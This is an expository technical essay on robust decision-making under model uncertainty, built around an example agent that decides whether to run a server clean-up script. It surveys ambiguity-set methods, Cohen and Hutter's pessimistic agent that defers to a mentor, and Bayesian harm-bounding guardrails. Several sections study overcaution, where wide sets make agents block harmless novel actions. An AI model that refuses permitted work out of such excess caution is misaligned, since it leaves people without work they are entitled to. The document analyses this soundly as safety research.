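Petrik and Russell's first alternative is a Bayesian credible set. The designer starts with a prior over transition probabilities and updates it on the data. The nominal model is the average of the posterior. For each state and action, the radius is the smallest that leaves out at most $\delta/(SA)$ of the posterior probability. The designer can find it by drawing many models from the posterior, sorting them by their distance from the average and taking the $1-\delta/(SA)$ quantile of those distances.

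If the server agent's prior treats all damage probabilities as equally likely, the upper limit of its credible set after 50 runs is 0.0897. Running the script then has a worst-case value of about +0.1, so the agent runs it. But a prior equivalent to having seen one more damaging run raises the limit to 0.116, and the agent refuses, so the decision is sensitive to the prior. A 95 per cent credible set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true damage probability given this dataset and this prior, whereas a 95 per cent confidence region contains it in at least 95 per cent of the datasets that could have arisen, whatever the true probability is.

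Their second alternative drops the requirement that the set should probably contain the true model. The agent needs a figure that its policy's true return is unlikely to fall below, so the set only has to contain some model that is at least as unfavourable as the truth for the policy the agent actually computes. In the server example, the single damage probability 0.0897 can replace the whole credible set. The true probability is almost certainly some other number, but it has a 95 per cent chance of being lower, so the worst-case value of +0.1 is exactly as safe as before.

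This freedom doesn't help when there are only two outcomes, because the credible set and the single point give the same worst case, but it can help a lot when there are many. A confidence region has to protect against errors in every direction, including those that would matter only if the agent valued the states differently, while a lower bound for one policy has to protect only against errors that would make that policy look better than it is.

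Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), uses this. It begins with a guess at the value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. For each state and action, it draws transition probabilities from the posterior, computes the expected value of the next state under each draw, and finds the level that all but a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of these expected values reach. It then picks a model whose expected value is at or below that level. Solving the robust problem with the chosen models produces a new value function. If the models are pessimistic enough for the new function too, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new function to its list of value functions, builds the smallest L1 balls that contain a sufficiently pessimistic model for every function on the list, and solves the problem again.

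When RSVF stops, its estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true return with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof relies on the Bayesian setting, in which fixing the data also fixes the value function computed from them, so only the true model remains uncertain. RSVF may never stop, in which case it can use credible sets for the states and actions that still fail the check.

Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a single update, in which one action leads to one of five states worth 1 to 5. Over 200 simulated datasets, with a permitted violation rate of 5 per cent, the bounds from Hoeffding and credible sets never exceeded the true value, so they were more conservative than required. RSVF's bound exceeded the true value about 5 per cent of the time and was the tightest of the three. The test favoured the Bayesian methods because the true probabilities came from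 the same prior that those methods used, so it gives little evidence of how they perform with a badly chosen prior.

RSVF was also too cautious in two full decision problems: RiverSwim, a standard test problem, and the control of a growing population. In both, it gave tighter bounds than the credible sets, but its violation rate fell to 0 per cent, the same as for the other methods. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found the bounds tighter by almost a factor of two in a similar population problem, again with no violations. They attributed the excess caution to the approximate construction of the sets, the adversary's freedom to choose the worst model separately for every state and action, and the method's division of the permitted error among them.

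Dividing the error rate among state-action pairs can be enough to stop the server agent from running the script. If the script were one of 80 pairs, its share of a 5 per cent error rate would be 0.0625 per cent. With the uniform prior and the same 50 runs, the limit on the damage probability would rise from 0.090 to 0.176, and the worst-case value of running the script would fall to about −9. The agent would refuse because of the number of other decisions it might face, even though its evidence about the script had not changed.

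More recently, Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, used the bootstrap to set the radius. They draw many artificial datasets from the observed frequencies, measure how far each one lies from the original, and take the 95th percentile of those distances as the radius. This works for any measure of distance and needs no general inequality. For the server record it gives a total variation radius of 0.04 and a highest damage probability of 0.06, so the agent runs the script. But if all 50 runs had been clean, every artificial dataset would have been clean too, and the radius would have been 0. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable for harm that has not happened yet, which is often the harm a cautious agent is meant to prevent. Petrik and Russell's tests had a similar weakness, because they kept the Hoeffding sets small by treating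 any transition missing from the data as impossible.

### Models that a test would confuse with the nominal one

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) argue that an agent should dismiss models it could statistically reject with a finite amount of data, but keep worrying about those that are hard to distinguish from its nominal model.

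To measure the difficulty, imagine an observer who knows that either the nominal model or one particular alternative produced the data, considers them equally likely, and picks whichever makes the data more probable. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the data's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the nominal model. The detection-error probability is the observer's average chance of picking the wrong one:

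$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\ell > 0 \mid \text{nominal}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\ell < 0 \mid \text{alternative}).$$

The detection-error probability is 0.5 when the two models are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different or the data record grows. The designer chooses a threshold, such as 0.1, and admits every alternative model for which this probability is at least that high.

With 50 runs, an observer comparing damage probabilities of 0.02 and 1/11 would pick the higher one after three or more damaging runs. This rule is wrong 7.8 per cent of the time if the true probability is 0.02 and 15.5 per cent of the time if it is 1/11. The average of the two, the detection-error probability, is 11.7 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the set therefore includes the break-even probability of 1/11, and the agent refuses to run the script. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the set extends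 only to 0.068 and the agent runs it. A damage probability of 0.2 has a detection-error probability of about 1 per cent, so the set [0, 0.2] would be hard to justify after 50 runs with one failure.

For data with normally distributed noise, the calculation has a simple form. If the alternative shifts the average by $w$ standard deviations in each period, the detection-error probability after $T$ periods is

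$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|w|\sqrt{T}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture that follows a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption data. In one of its models, consumption grows by 0.495 per cent a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A detection-error probability of 10 per cent corresponds to $w = 2 \times 1.28/\sqrt{235}$, or about 0.167. Almost 59 years of data therefore leave room for an alternative in which average growth is about 1.65 per cent a year instead of 1.98.

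That seemingly small doubt has a large effect on a consumer who expects the lower growth to continue forever. In the lecture's calculations, the consumer prices assets like someone with no doubts and a risk-aversion coefficient of about 34, where 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. A model that is statistically close to the nominal one can still change the decision a great deal, especially when its effects accumulate.

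Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their imaginary test is too simple, because it compares only two models, requires a choice after a fixed amount of data, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the server example, mistaking a dangerous script for a safe one does much more harm than the reverse, but the detection-error probability does not reflect this. For complicated models, they also replace the exact probability with an upper bound. In the consumption example, the bound is 22 per cent and the exact probability is 10 per cent. A designer who calibrated the bound to 10 per cent would get a wider set than intended, admitting growth shifts 40 per cent larger.

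Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to the order in which economists usually apply the method. The economist sets a level of caution, solves the decision problem, finds the worst-case model and checks whether it would be too easy to detect. If so, the economist lowers the caution and tries again. The resulting set depends on the decision, so the same agent with the same evidence can end up with different sets for different tasks. Balter and Pelsser instead fix the set beforehand. They admit a model if a test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ would miss it with a probability of at least $\beta$. For processes with continuous random fluctuations, the radius is

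$$k = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k$ limits the shift in the process's average rate of change, in units of its noise, at every moment. With the common choices of 5 per cent for $\alpha$ and 20 per cent for $\beta$, this comes to $2.48/\sqrt{T}$. A model at the limit would have a detection-error probability of about 11 per cent, close to the threshold in the consumption example.

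The set includes models that shift the average by a constant amount, as well as models whose shift varies over time and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A varying shift can also change the variance and shape of the outcomes. Balter and Pelsser prove that none of these models is easier to detect than one that applies the largest permitted shift at all times, so a single calculation covers them all. Over the whole horizon, a model at the limit has a KL divergence of 3.08 nats from the nominal model and an L1 distance of 1.57, out of a possible 2. Two models can therefore assign very different probabilities to entire histories and still count as hard to distinguish, because a test is based on only one history.

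Here $T$ is the future period over which the designer expects the process to keep its present structure, not the length of the past record. Balter and Pelsser argue that the designer has already used the past data to build the nominal model and should not rely on the same limited data to decide how wrong that model could be. An ordinary one-sided confidence bound corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$ with $T$ as the number of past observations, and its radius is about a third smaller for the same number of periods.

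The table applies the standards to the server example. In the last row, we assume that the nominal model comes from the operators' 50 runs and that conditions will stay the same for another 50.

| Standard for including a model | Highest damage probability | Worst-case value of running | Choice if fallback is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding region, 95% | 0.212 | −13.3 | fallback |
| Credible set, uniform prior, 95% | 0.090 | 0.1 | run |
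| Credible set, prior with one extra damaging run, 95% | 0.116 | −2.8 | fallback |
| Bootstrap, 95% | 0.060 | 3.4 | run |
| Detection-error probability of at least 10% | 0.098 | −0.7 | fallback |
| Detection-error probability of at least 20% | 0.068 | 2.5 | run |
| Test with 5% false alarms misses at least 20% of the time | 0.096 | −0.6 | fallback |

Four of the seven sets have the same 95 per cent label, but the agent runs the script under only two of those four, so the confidence level alone does not determine how cautious an agent will be. The payoffs don't affect the highest damage probability in any row, so whether the agent acts depends on which side of 0.091 that probability happens to fall.

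### Choosing the radius by its effect on decisions

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, similarly argue that there is no reason to expect a conventional confidence level to produce good decisions on new data. One alternative is cross-validation. The designer sets aside part of the data, uses the rest to compute the maxmin decision for each candidate radius, and scores each decision on the part set aside. After repeating this with different parts, the designer keeps the radius with the best average score.

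Cross-validation is little help in choosing a radius for the server record. Suppose we split the 50 runs into five groups of ten and hold out each group in turn. An agent that always runs the script scores 7.8 per run on average, and one that never runs it scores 0. With any total variation radius from 0 to about 0.066, the agent runs the script in all five rounds and so scores 7.8. These scores are evidence for running the script, but they give no basis for choosing among these radii, which differ only in how they protect against damage rates not seen in the record.

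Gotoh and colleagues point out that cross-validation optimizes only average performance. A robust decision sometimes does better on average than the nominal one, but not always, and the gain is usually small. A wide set is mainly meant to limit the harm if the model is wrong, so they measure that benefit separately. Their worst-case sensitivity is the rate at which a decision's worst-case expected loss starts to rise as the radius grows from zero. For total variation sets, it equals the gap between the best and worst outcomes. For KL sets, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcomes under the nominal model.

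The designer can then compute the maxmin decision for many radii and plot each decision's average cost against its sensitivity. In one of Gotoh and colleagues' examples, a shop chooses how much stock to order when demand is usually low but occasionally very high. Ignoring ambiguity, it orders 24 units, for an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. A radius of 0.114 on their scale lowers the sensitivity by 10 per cent, to 190, and the profit by 22 per cent, to 10.3. A radius of 1.7 raises the order to 44 units and lowers the sensitivity only slightly more, to 186, while the profit drops to 3.3. Gotoh and colleagues leave the choice of radius to the decision maker, but few would give up another 7 units of profit to lower the sensitivity by another 4.

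The plot is less useful for an agent that can only act or decline. For the server agent, running the script has an average value of 7.8 and a sensitivity of 110, while declining has 0 for both. Randomising between them, or running the script on only some servers, gives points on the straight line between the two. Average value therefore falls at a constant rate as sensitivity is reduced, and the designer still has to decide how much average value a given reduction in sensitivity is worth.

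When robustness would reduce expected reward too much, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the problem as well as the radius. The shop could pay its supplier for the right to return unsold stock, which lowers its sensitivity at an order of 44 from 186 to 178 without reducing its expected profit, provided the supplier charges a fair price. The server agent could make a backup first. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 1 but reduces the loss from damage from 100 to 20. Running the script is then worth $9 - 30p$, which is still 3 at a damage probability of 0.2, the worst case in the full set [0, 0.2]. The agent therefore runs the script without anyone having to justify a narrower set.

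The shape of the set can matter as much as its radius. In the shop example, a set that limits how much any outcome's probability can rise relative to its nominal value leads the shop to order 18 units, below the 24 it would order if it ignored ambiguity. Both this set and the one that leads to an order of 44 units count as robust, but they protect against different errors.

### Rare extreme events

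Shen and colleagues found that the usual shape of the set makes planners overcautious about investment in wind, solar power and storage, where they have to consider rare spells of very low renewable output. Planners often use the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a mass to be moved between outcomes and multiplies the amount moved by the distance between them.

In a small example, demand is usually between 1 and 2 but reaches 4 with a probability of 1 per cent. Moving 0.075 of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4 produces a Wasserstein distance of $0.075 \times 2 = 0.15$, which equals the radius. Under the worst-case model, the extreme event therefore has a probability of 8.5 per cent, and the planner builds 1.5 units of extra capacity, the maximum allowed, instead of 0.5. Wasserstein distance limits how much probability moves and how far, but not how many times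 more likely a rare event becomes. Total variation does not limit this ratio either. A radius of 0.05 can raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.55, an increase of a tenth, or from 0.02 to 0.07, which is three and a half times as high.

KL divergence penalises large relative increases in probability more heavily than Wasserstein distance does, so Shen and colleagues use a weighted combination of the two. In the small example, this lowers the worst-case probability of the extreme event from 8.5 to 4.8 per cent. They also tested the method on a model of a five-node power network, using ten years of weather and demand data. The Wasserstein set raised the probability of the extreme scenario from 2.2 to 15 per cent, while the combined set raised it to 7.5 per cent. The radii of both sets came from the same bootstrap at the 95 per cent level, so the difference was due to the shape of the sets.

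The less cautious plan had half as much energy storage as the more cautious one. On later data that the planners had not used, it cost 8.5 per cent less on normal days and was about as reliable on extreme days, leaving 165 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, compared with 166. This is good evidence that the Wasserstein set was wasteful in that network, but the test covered only the kinds of extreme weather found in one decade of records. As in any KL set, every model in the combined set also gives zero probability to events that have zero probability in the nominal model, such as a drought worse than any in the data.

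### When deployment differs from the data

All of these methods can fail if the agent works in conditions that the data do not represent. Petrik and Russell's guarantees assume that the recorded transitions follow the same probabilities the agent will face. If they do not, more data can lead to worse choices. Suppose the operators had run the script 10,000 times on older servers, with damage in 200 runs. The 95 per cent Hoeffding region would cover damage probabilities from about 0.006 to 0.034. On a new type of server with a damage probability of 0.2, the agent would run the script and lose an average of 12 each time.

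Detection-error probabilities calculated from past data have the same weakness, because they show only which models data from the old servers could have revealed. Balter and Pelsser's radius does not shrink as past data accumulate, but it assumes that nothing fundamental changes before the end of a horizon that the designer has to choose by judgment. Cross-validation scores decisions on more data from the old servers. Worst-case sensitivity doesn't estimate which models are likely, but it describes the effect of small errors, and the error from moving to a different type of server may not be small.

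A designer can also add specific worries to the set. Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, build a set from a baseline model, alternatives that the decision maker names, and unnamed models that are statistically close to any of these. For the server agent, one named alternative might be that the new machines store their files differently and the script deletes the wrong ones. The paper opens with a test proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, which says that a worst-case rule is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution is reasonable, given what one believes. For any of the methods, a designer can work out the worst-case model and ask whether anyone would take it seriously.

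It also helps to divide the radius into one part for sampling error and another for differences between the old and new conditions. With 10,000 runs on the older servers, sampling error takes up 0.014 of the 0.071 the server agent can tolerate. The agent will therefore run the script only if the designer can argue, from knowledge of the machines, that the new servers' damage probability is within about 0.057 of the old servers'. More runs on the old servers would reduce the sampling error, but could never raise that allowance above 0.071.

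## Cohen and Hutter's proof linking set size to safety

A designer can add a specific worry to the ambiguity set only if somebody has thought of it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent whose set, if wide enough, automatically contains worries, even those nobody has thought of. They prove that this agent will probably never be the first to cause an event from a very broad class, which includes disasters nobody described to it. But a set that wide also blocks harmless new actions, so the agent needs a mentor to defer to.

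### How the agent chooses

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. These probabilities may depend on the entire history, so the theory also covers environments in which no situation repeats. The agent starts with a countable class of world-models, gives each model $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

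To form its ambiguity set, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. The result is a credible set of whole world-models. With posterior weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, for example, the agent keeps two models if $\beta$ is 0.8 and four if it is 0.98. It then follows the maxmin policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

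where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected discounted reward under model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent recomputes the set at every step.

The mentor, a person or a trusted policy, can choose an action on the agent's behalf. The agent defers to the mentor in two situations. The first is the zero condition, in which every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The second is when the mentor might do much better than the agent. To check for this, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, then calculates the value that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, which could be uniform between 0 and 2.

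This second rule lets the server agent learn about its script even though it would never run the script itself. The payoffs can be rescaled so that damage is worth almost 0, leaving the server alone about 0.91, and a successful run 1. If the agent draws the nominal model and a mentor who always runs the script, that mentor would earn 0.98 on average. This is 0.07 more than the agent's worst-case value, so with a uniform margin the agent defers about 3.5 per cent of the time. When it defers, the mentor runs the script.

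### Why the agent respects precedent

Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $E$ be any event that has never happened and that a computer can recognise from the history and the action just taken. Let $\mu_E$ be a world that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter's model class contains every world-model computable within certain limits on time and memory. Checking for $E$ adds little to the time and memory needed to compute $\mu$, so $\mu_E$ is also in the class if the total stays within those limits.

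Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore raises and lowers their weights together, and the ratio between them stays at its starting value,

$$c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}.$$

Unlike the alternatives in the previous section, which enough data would eventually expose, $\mu_E$ is impossible to distinguish from the truth before $E$ happens.

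The proof next shows that the posterior weight of the true world $\mu$ is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. When $\mu$ generates the data, the reciprocal of this weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever growing $k$-fold. If the probability were higher, someone could buy a share whose price followed the martingale, sell it once the price had grown $k$-fold, and profit on average, which is impossible when the price has no upward trend. So with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, the weight of $\mu$ always stays above $w(\mu)/k$, and the weight of $\mu_E$ always stays above $c_E w(\mu)/k$.

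The models outside the ambiguity set have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so any single model with more weight than that must be inside. Setting $k = c_E w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ therefore keeps $\mu_E$ in the set for as long as $E$ has not happened. While it is there, any policy whose next action would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause $E$ itself. The probability that this holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

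$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $1-\beta$ is the share of belief the agent may ignore, $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world, and $c_E$ is the weight of the copy relative to the original. Simple events tend to have a larger $c_E$ than complicated ones, because a prior that favours simple models penalises a short extra clause less than a long one.

### How wide the set has to be

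Suppose $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$. Their product is 0.00001, so for 95 per cent assurance $1-\beta$ can be at most $0.05 \times 0.00001 = 0.0000005$, and $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999995. Even $\beta = 0.95$ gives a bound of $1 - 5{,}000$, which is negative and so guarantees nothing, though the agent might still avoid $E$.

Experience can raise one of the two factors, the prior weight of the true world. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised the true world's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, the permitted value of $1-\beta$ would rise fiftyfold, to 0.000025. But experience without $E$ does not change $c_E$, so in this example $1-\beta$ can never exceed 0.00005.

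A value of 0.001 for $c_E$ is also generous. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about ten bits to describe. For an event that takes 100 bits, $c_E$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and $1-\beta$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-34}$. The designer doesn't know $w(\mu)$ either, and can't calculate $c_E$ for a disaster nobody has imagined. For any given event, the theorem proves that some $\beta$ below 1 is safe enough, but in practice the designer can't use it to find that $\beta$.

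### Harmless novelty and the mentor

The proof holds whether or not $E$ is bad. The same argument that keeps the agent from wiping a disk for the first time also keeps it from running a harmless script on a new type of server or saving a file in a new format. The designer can't set $\beta$ to block only the harmful events, because whenever the copy for one event has enough weight to stay in the set, so do the copies for all unprecedented events with the same or a larger $c_E$. Simple, harmless novelties are therefore among the first things that a widening set rules out.

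Sometimes every available action is unprecedented. For example, let $E$ be the arrival of the thousandth time step. As that step begins, every action, including doing nothing, counts as causing $E$ and earns 0 from then on under $\mu_E$. All actions therefore tie at the worst possible value, and an agent without a mentor might do anything, including something disastrous. The proof relies on the mentor in this case, so deferral is part of the safety guarantee as well as a way to keep the agent useful.

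The mentor's action also removes the obstacle. Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually observes never fall below some positive minimum, although its models allow for a reward of 0. When the mentor acts at step 1,000 and a positive reward arrives, the weight of $\mu_E$ drops to 0 at once, because $\mu_E$ had assigned that reward probability 0. Likewise, when the mentor runs the script once, this eliminates the model in which the first run ruins everything. The model in which the second run does so remains, but models that place the disaster at later and later runs become more complicated, and eventually they have too little weight to enter the set.

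A precedent can also remove the theorem's protection. If the mentor once damages a server, the theorem no longer covers damage to another, and the agent has to rely on its ordinary estimates of reward. The event "two servers damaged" would still be unprecedented, so the theorem would cover it.

If the agent can recognise which actions the mentor would never take, the theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them. The agent does more than imitate the mentor, as another of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows. The mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent learns that heads earns more and, in the long run, chooses it more than half the time.

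The same example shows a gap in the guarantee. Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would have only a small chance of ever happening, but with the pessimistic agent it is certain to happen. The theorem allows this because it covers only the final step that causes $E$. For $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent pushes the record towards heads, and then one of the mentor's own tosses probably causes $E$. With a more serious $E$, an agent could lead a mentor into a situation the mentor would never have reached alone, and the mentor might then make the fatal move without recognising it.

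### What happens in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, to within any margin, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. Both results rest on a lemma that the top-ranked models all come to predict the outcomes of the agent's actual behaviour correctly. If the mentor still seemed able to do better, the agent would keep deferring, see the outcomes, and learn to value the mentor's way of acting. The positive floor on rewards ensures that the zero condition arises only finitely many times.

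The performance result compares the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. If the agent has already done something irreversible, it only has to do as well as the mentor could from there. The performance result alone would therefore allow an early disaster, which is one reason the precedent theorem matters.

Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up or how often it defers along the way. They explain that bounds on regret are impossible in fully general environments because of traps, which are mistakes with permanent consequences. If two worlds differ only in which of two untried actions is the trap, no agent can do well in both without help or extra information. Bounds are possible under stronger assumptions, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes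 the truth.

They also have no practical algorithm. Their procedure approximates the agent's policy by considering every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two possibilities per step, there are about $10^{138}$ sequences. A smaller model class would make the posterior easier to compute, but the proofs require the class to contain the true world, which is much harder to believe of a small class.

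Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could still outperform people, who often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. That seems plausible, but the example above needed $\beta = 0.9999995$. An agent that cautious can count on exploiting only patterns that are almost certain, so the argument that it would perform well is much weaker.

### Bounding the probability of harm

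*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a narrower task than choosing a policy. It describes a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be above a threshold. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the highest one given by any plausible theory of the world.

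Theories are ranked by posterior weight, and a theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the plausible set forever. When it does, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is always at least the true probability. The proof uses the same martingale argument as the precedent theorem, and it holds even if the kind of data the agent receives changes over time.

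Suppose three theories put the probability of damage at 0.02, 0.09 and 0.5, and their posterior weights are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, respectively. The guardrail rejects the script if any theory it keeps puts that probability above the break-even value of 1/11. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps the first two theories and lets the agent run the script. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps all three and rejects the script, although the posterior-weighted average probability of damage is only about 0.035.

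Bengio and colleagues prove that if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail eventually needs to check only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. In the example that is the first theory, so the guardrail would accept the script. But the guarantee holds only after some unknown amount of data, and an agent whose choices affect what it sees does not receive independent draws.

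With a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth, 95 per cent assurance requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0005. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed $1-\beta$ to be a thousand times smaller. The two thresholds are comparable because each rule is sure to keep any model whose weight exceeds its threshold. The factor of a thousand is $1/c_E$, which comes from guarding against an event that nobody has defined. Bengio and colleagues avoid this factor because they need to keep only the truth in the set, not its doomed copies as well, but somebody then has to specify harm and supply informative data about it.

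Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An arm's average reward depended on how many features it shared with a hidden pattern, and the machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting. When $\alpha$ was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the harm probability over all theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The hidden pattern was drawn from 1,024 equally likely patterns, so a 95 per cent guarantee would have required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, well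 into the range where the guardrail blocks nearly all actions.

The experiment also shows that accurate harm estimates aren't enough to prevent explosions. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Simple theories that wrongly predict harm from a harmless action can fit any amount of data, as $\mu_E$ does. The researchers suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter did.

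### Later work

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to models of the mentor instead of models of the world. Developers often train an agent to earn reward while penalising KL divergence from a policy that imitates trusted people. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can fail in new situations. A good Bayesian imitator must assign some probability to people switching to a simple, high-reward behaviour after an unprecedented event, so the agent can adopt that behaviour with little KL divergence, however much training data there is.

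Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has in any plausible model of the mentor, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the mentor runs the script with probability 0.7 in one model and 0.4 in another, the imitator runs it with probability 0.4, leaves the server alone with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.3. As long as the true model of the mentor is in the set, any policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the mentor.

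The cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, which gives some information about how fast the requests for help decline. That still permits an unlimited number of requests. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and never stop asking. Cohen and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. They are wary of replacing the imitator's set of models with a handful of trained ones, since those might all miss the same possibility.

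*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses the lack of finite-time results. Its agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its current state is close to one in which it has already consulted the mentor, and asks for help otherwise. The aim is for total regret over a whole run to shrink towards 0 as the planned length of the run grows, a much stronger target than eventually matching the mentor. The agent doesn't have to search through every computable world, but it does need a measure of distance under which nearby states call for similar actions. Superficial similarity may not be enough, because two servers can look almost identical but differ in the one setting that makes the script dangerous.

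The other line of research has moved away from worst-case choice. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to approximate the Bayesian posterior, so that it reports probabilities averaged over theories instead of the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. A guardrail then withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. For example, raising the probability of harm from 0.1 to 2 per cent increases the log-odds by about 3. This guardrail resembles the averaging one from the slot-machine experiment, with some margin for error, and it prevents one unlikely theory from blocking an action.

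The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. It shows that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. Given both numbers, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that they are small. Bengio and colleagues support that claim with arguments but no measurements. They specify what a working system would have to do but don't build one. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

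The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding is itself risky, and that an agent taking actions needs a cautious default. Leaving the server alone would not qualify as such a default if the server might fail without a clean-up.

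## Alpha-maxmin and sets that widen with the stakes

An agent that averages over theories, as Bengio and colleagues' later guardrail does, needs a weight for each of them. An agent that has only a set of plausible models can still soften its caution by looking at the best model in the set as well as the worst. The alpha-maxmin rule gives each action the value

$$V_\alpha(a) = \alpha \min_{p \in P} E_p[u(a)] + (1-\alpha) \max_{p \in P} E_p[u(a)],$$

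where $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on the worst case. At $\alpha = 1$ this is plain maxmin. At $\alpha = 0$ it is maxmax, which judges every action by the model most favourable to it.

With the set [0, 0.2], running the clean-up script is worth −12 at worst and 10 at best, so its alpha-maxmin value is $10 - 22\alpha$. Leaving the server alone is worth 0 under every model. The agent therefore runs the script when $\alpha$ is below 10/22, or about 0.45. Since $10 - 22\alpha$ equals $10 - 110 \times 0.2\alpha$, the agent in effect treats the damage probability as $0.2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, that probability is 0.06 and the script's alpha-maxmin value is 3.4.

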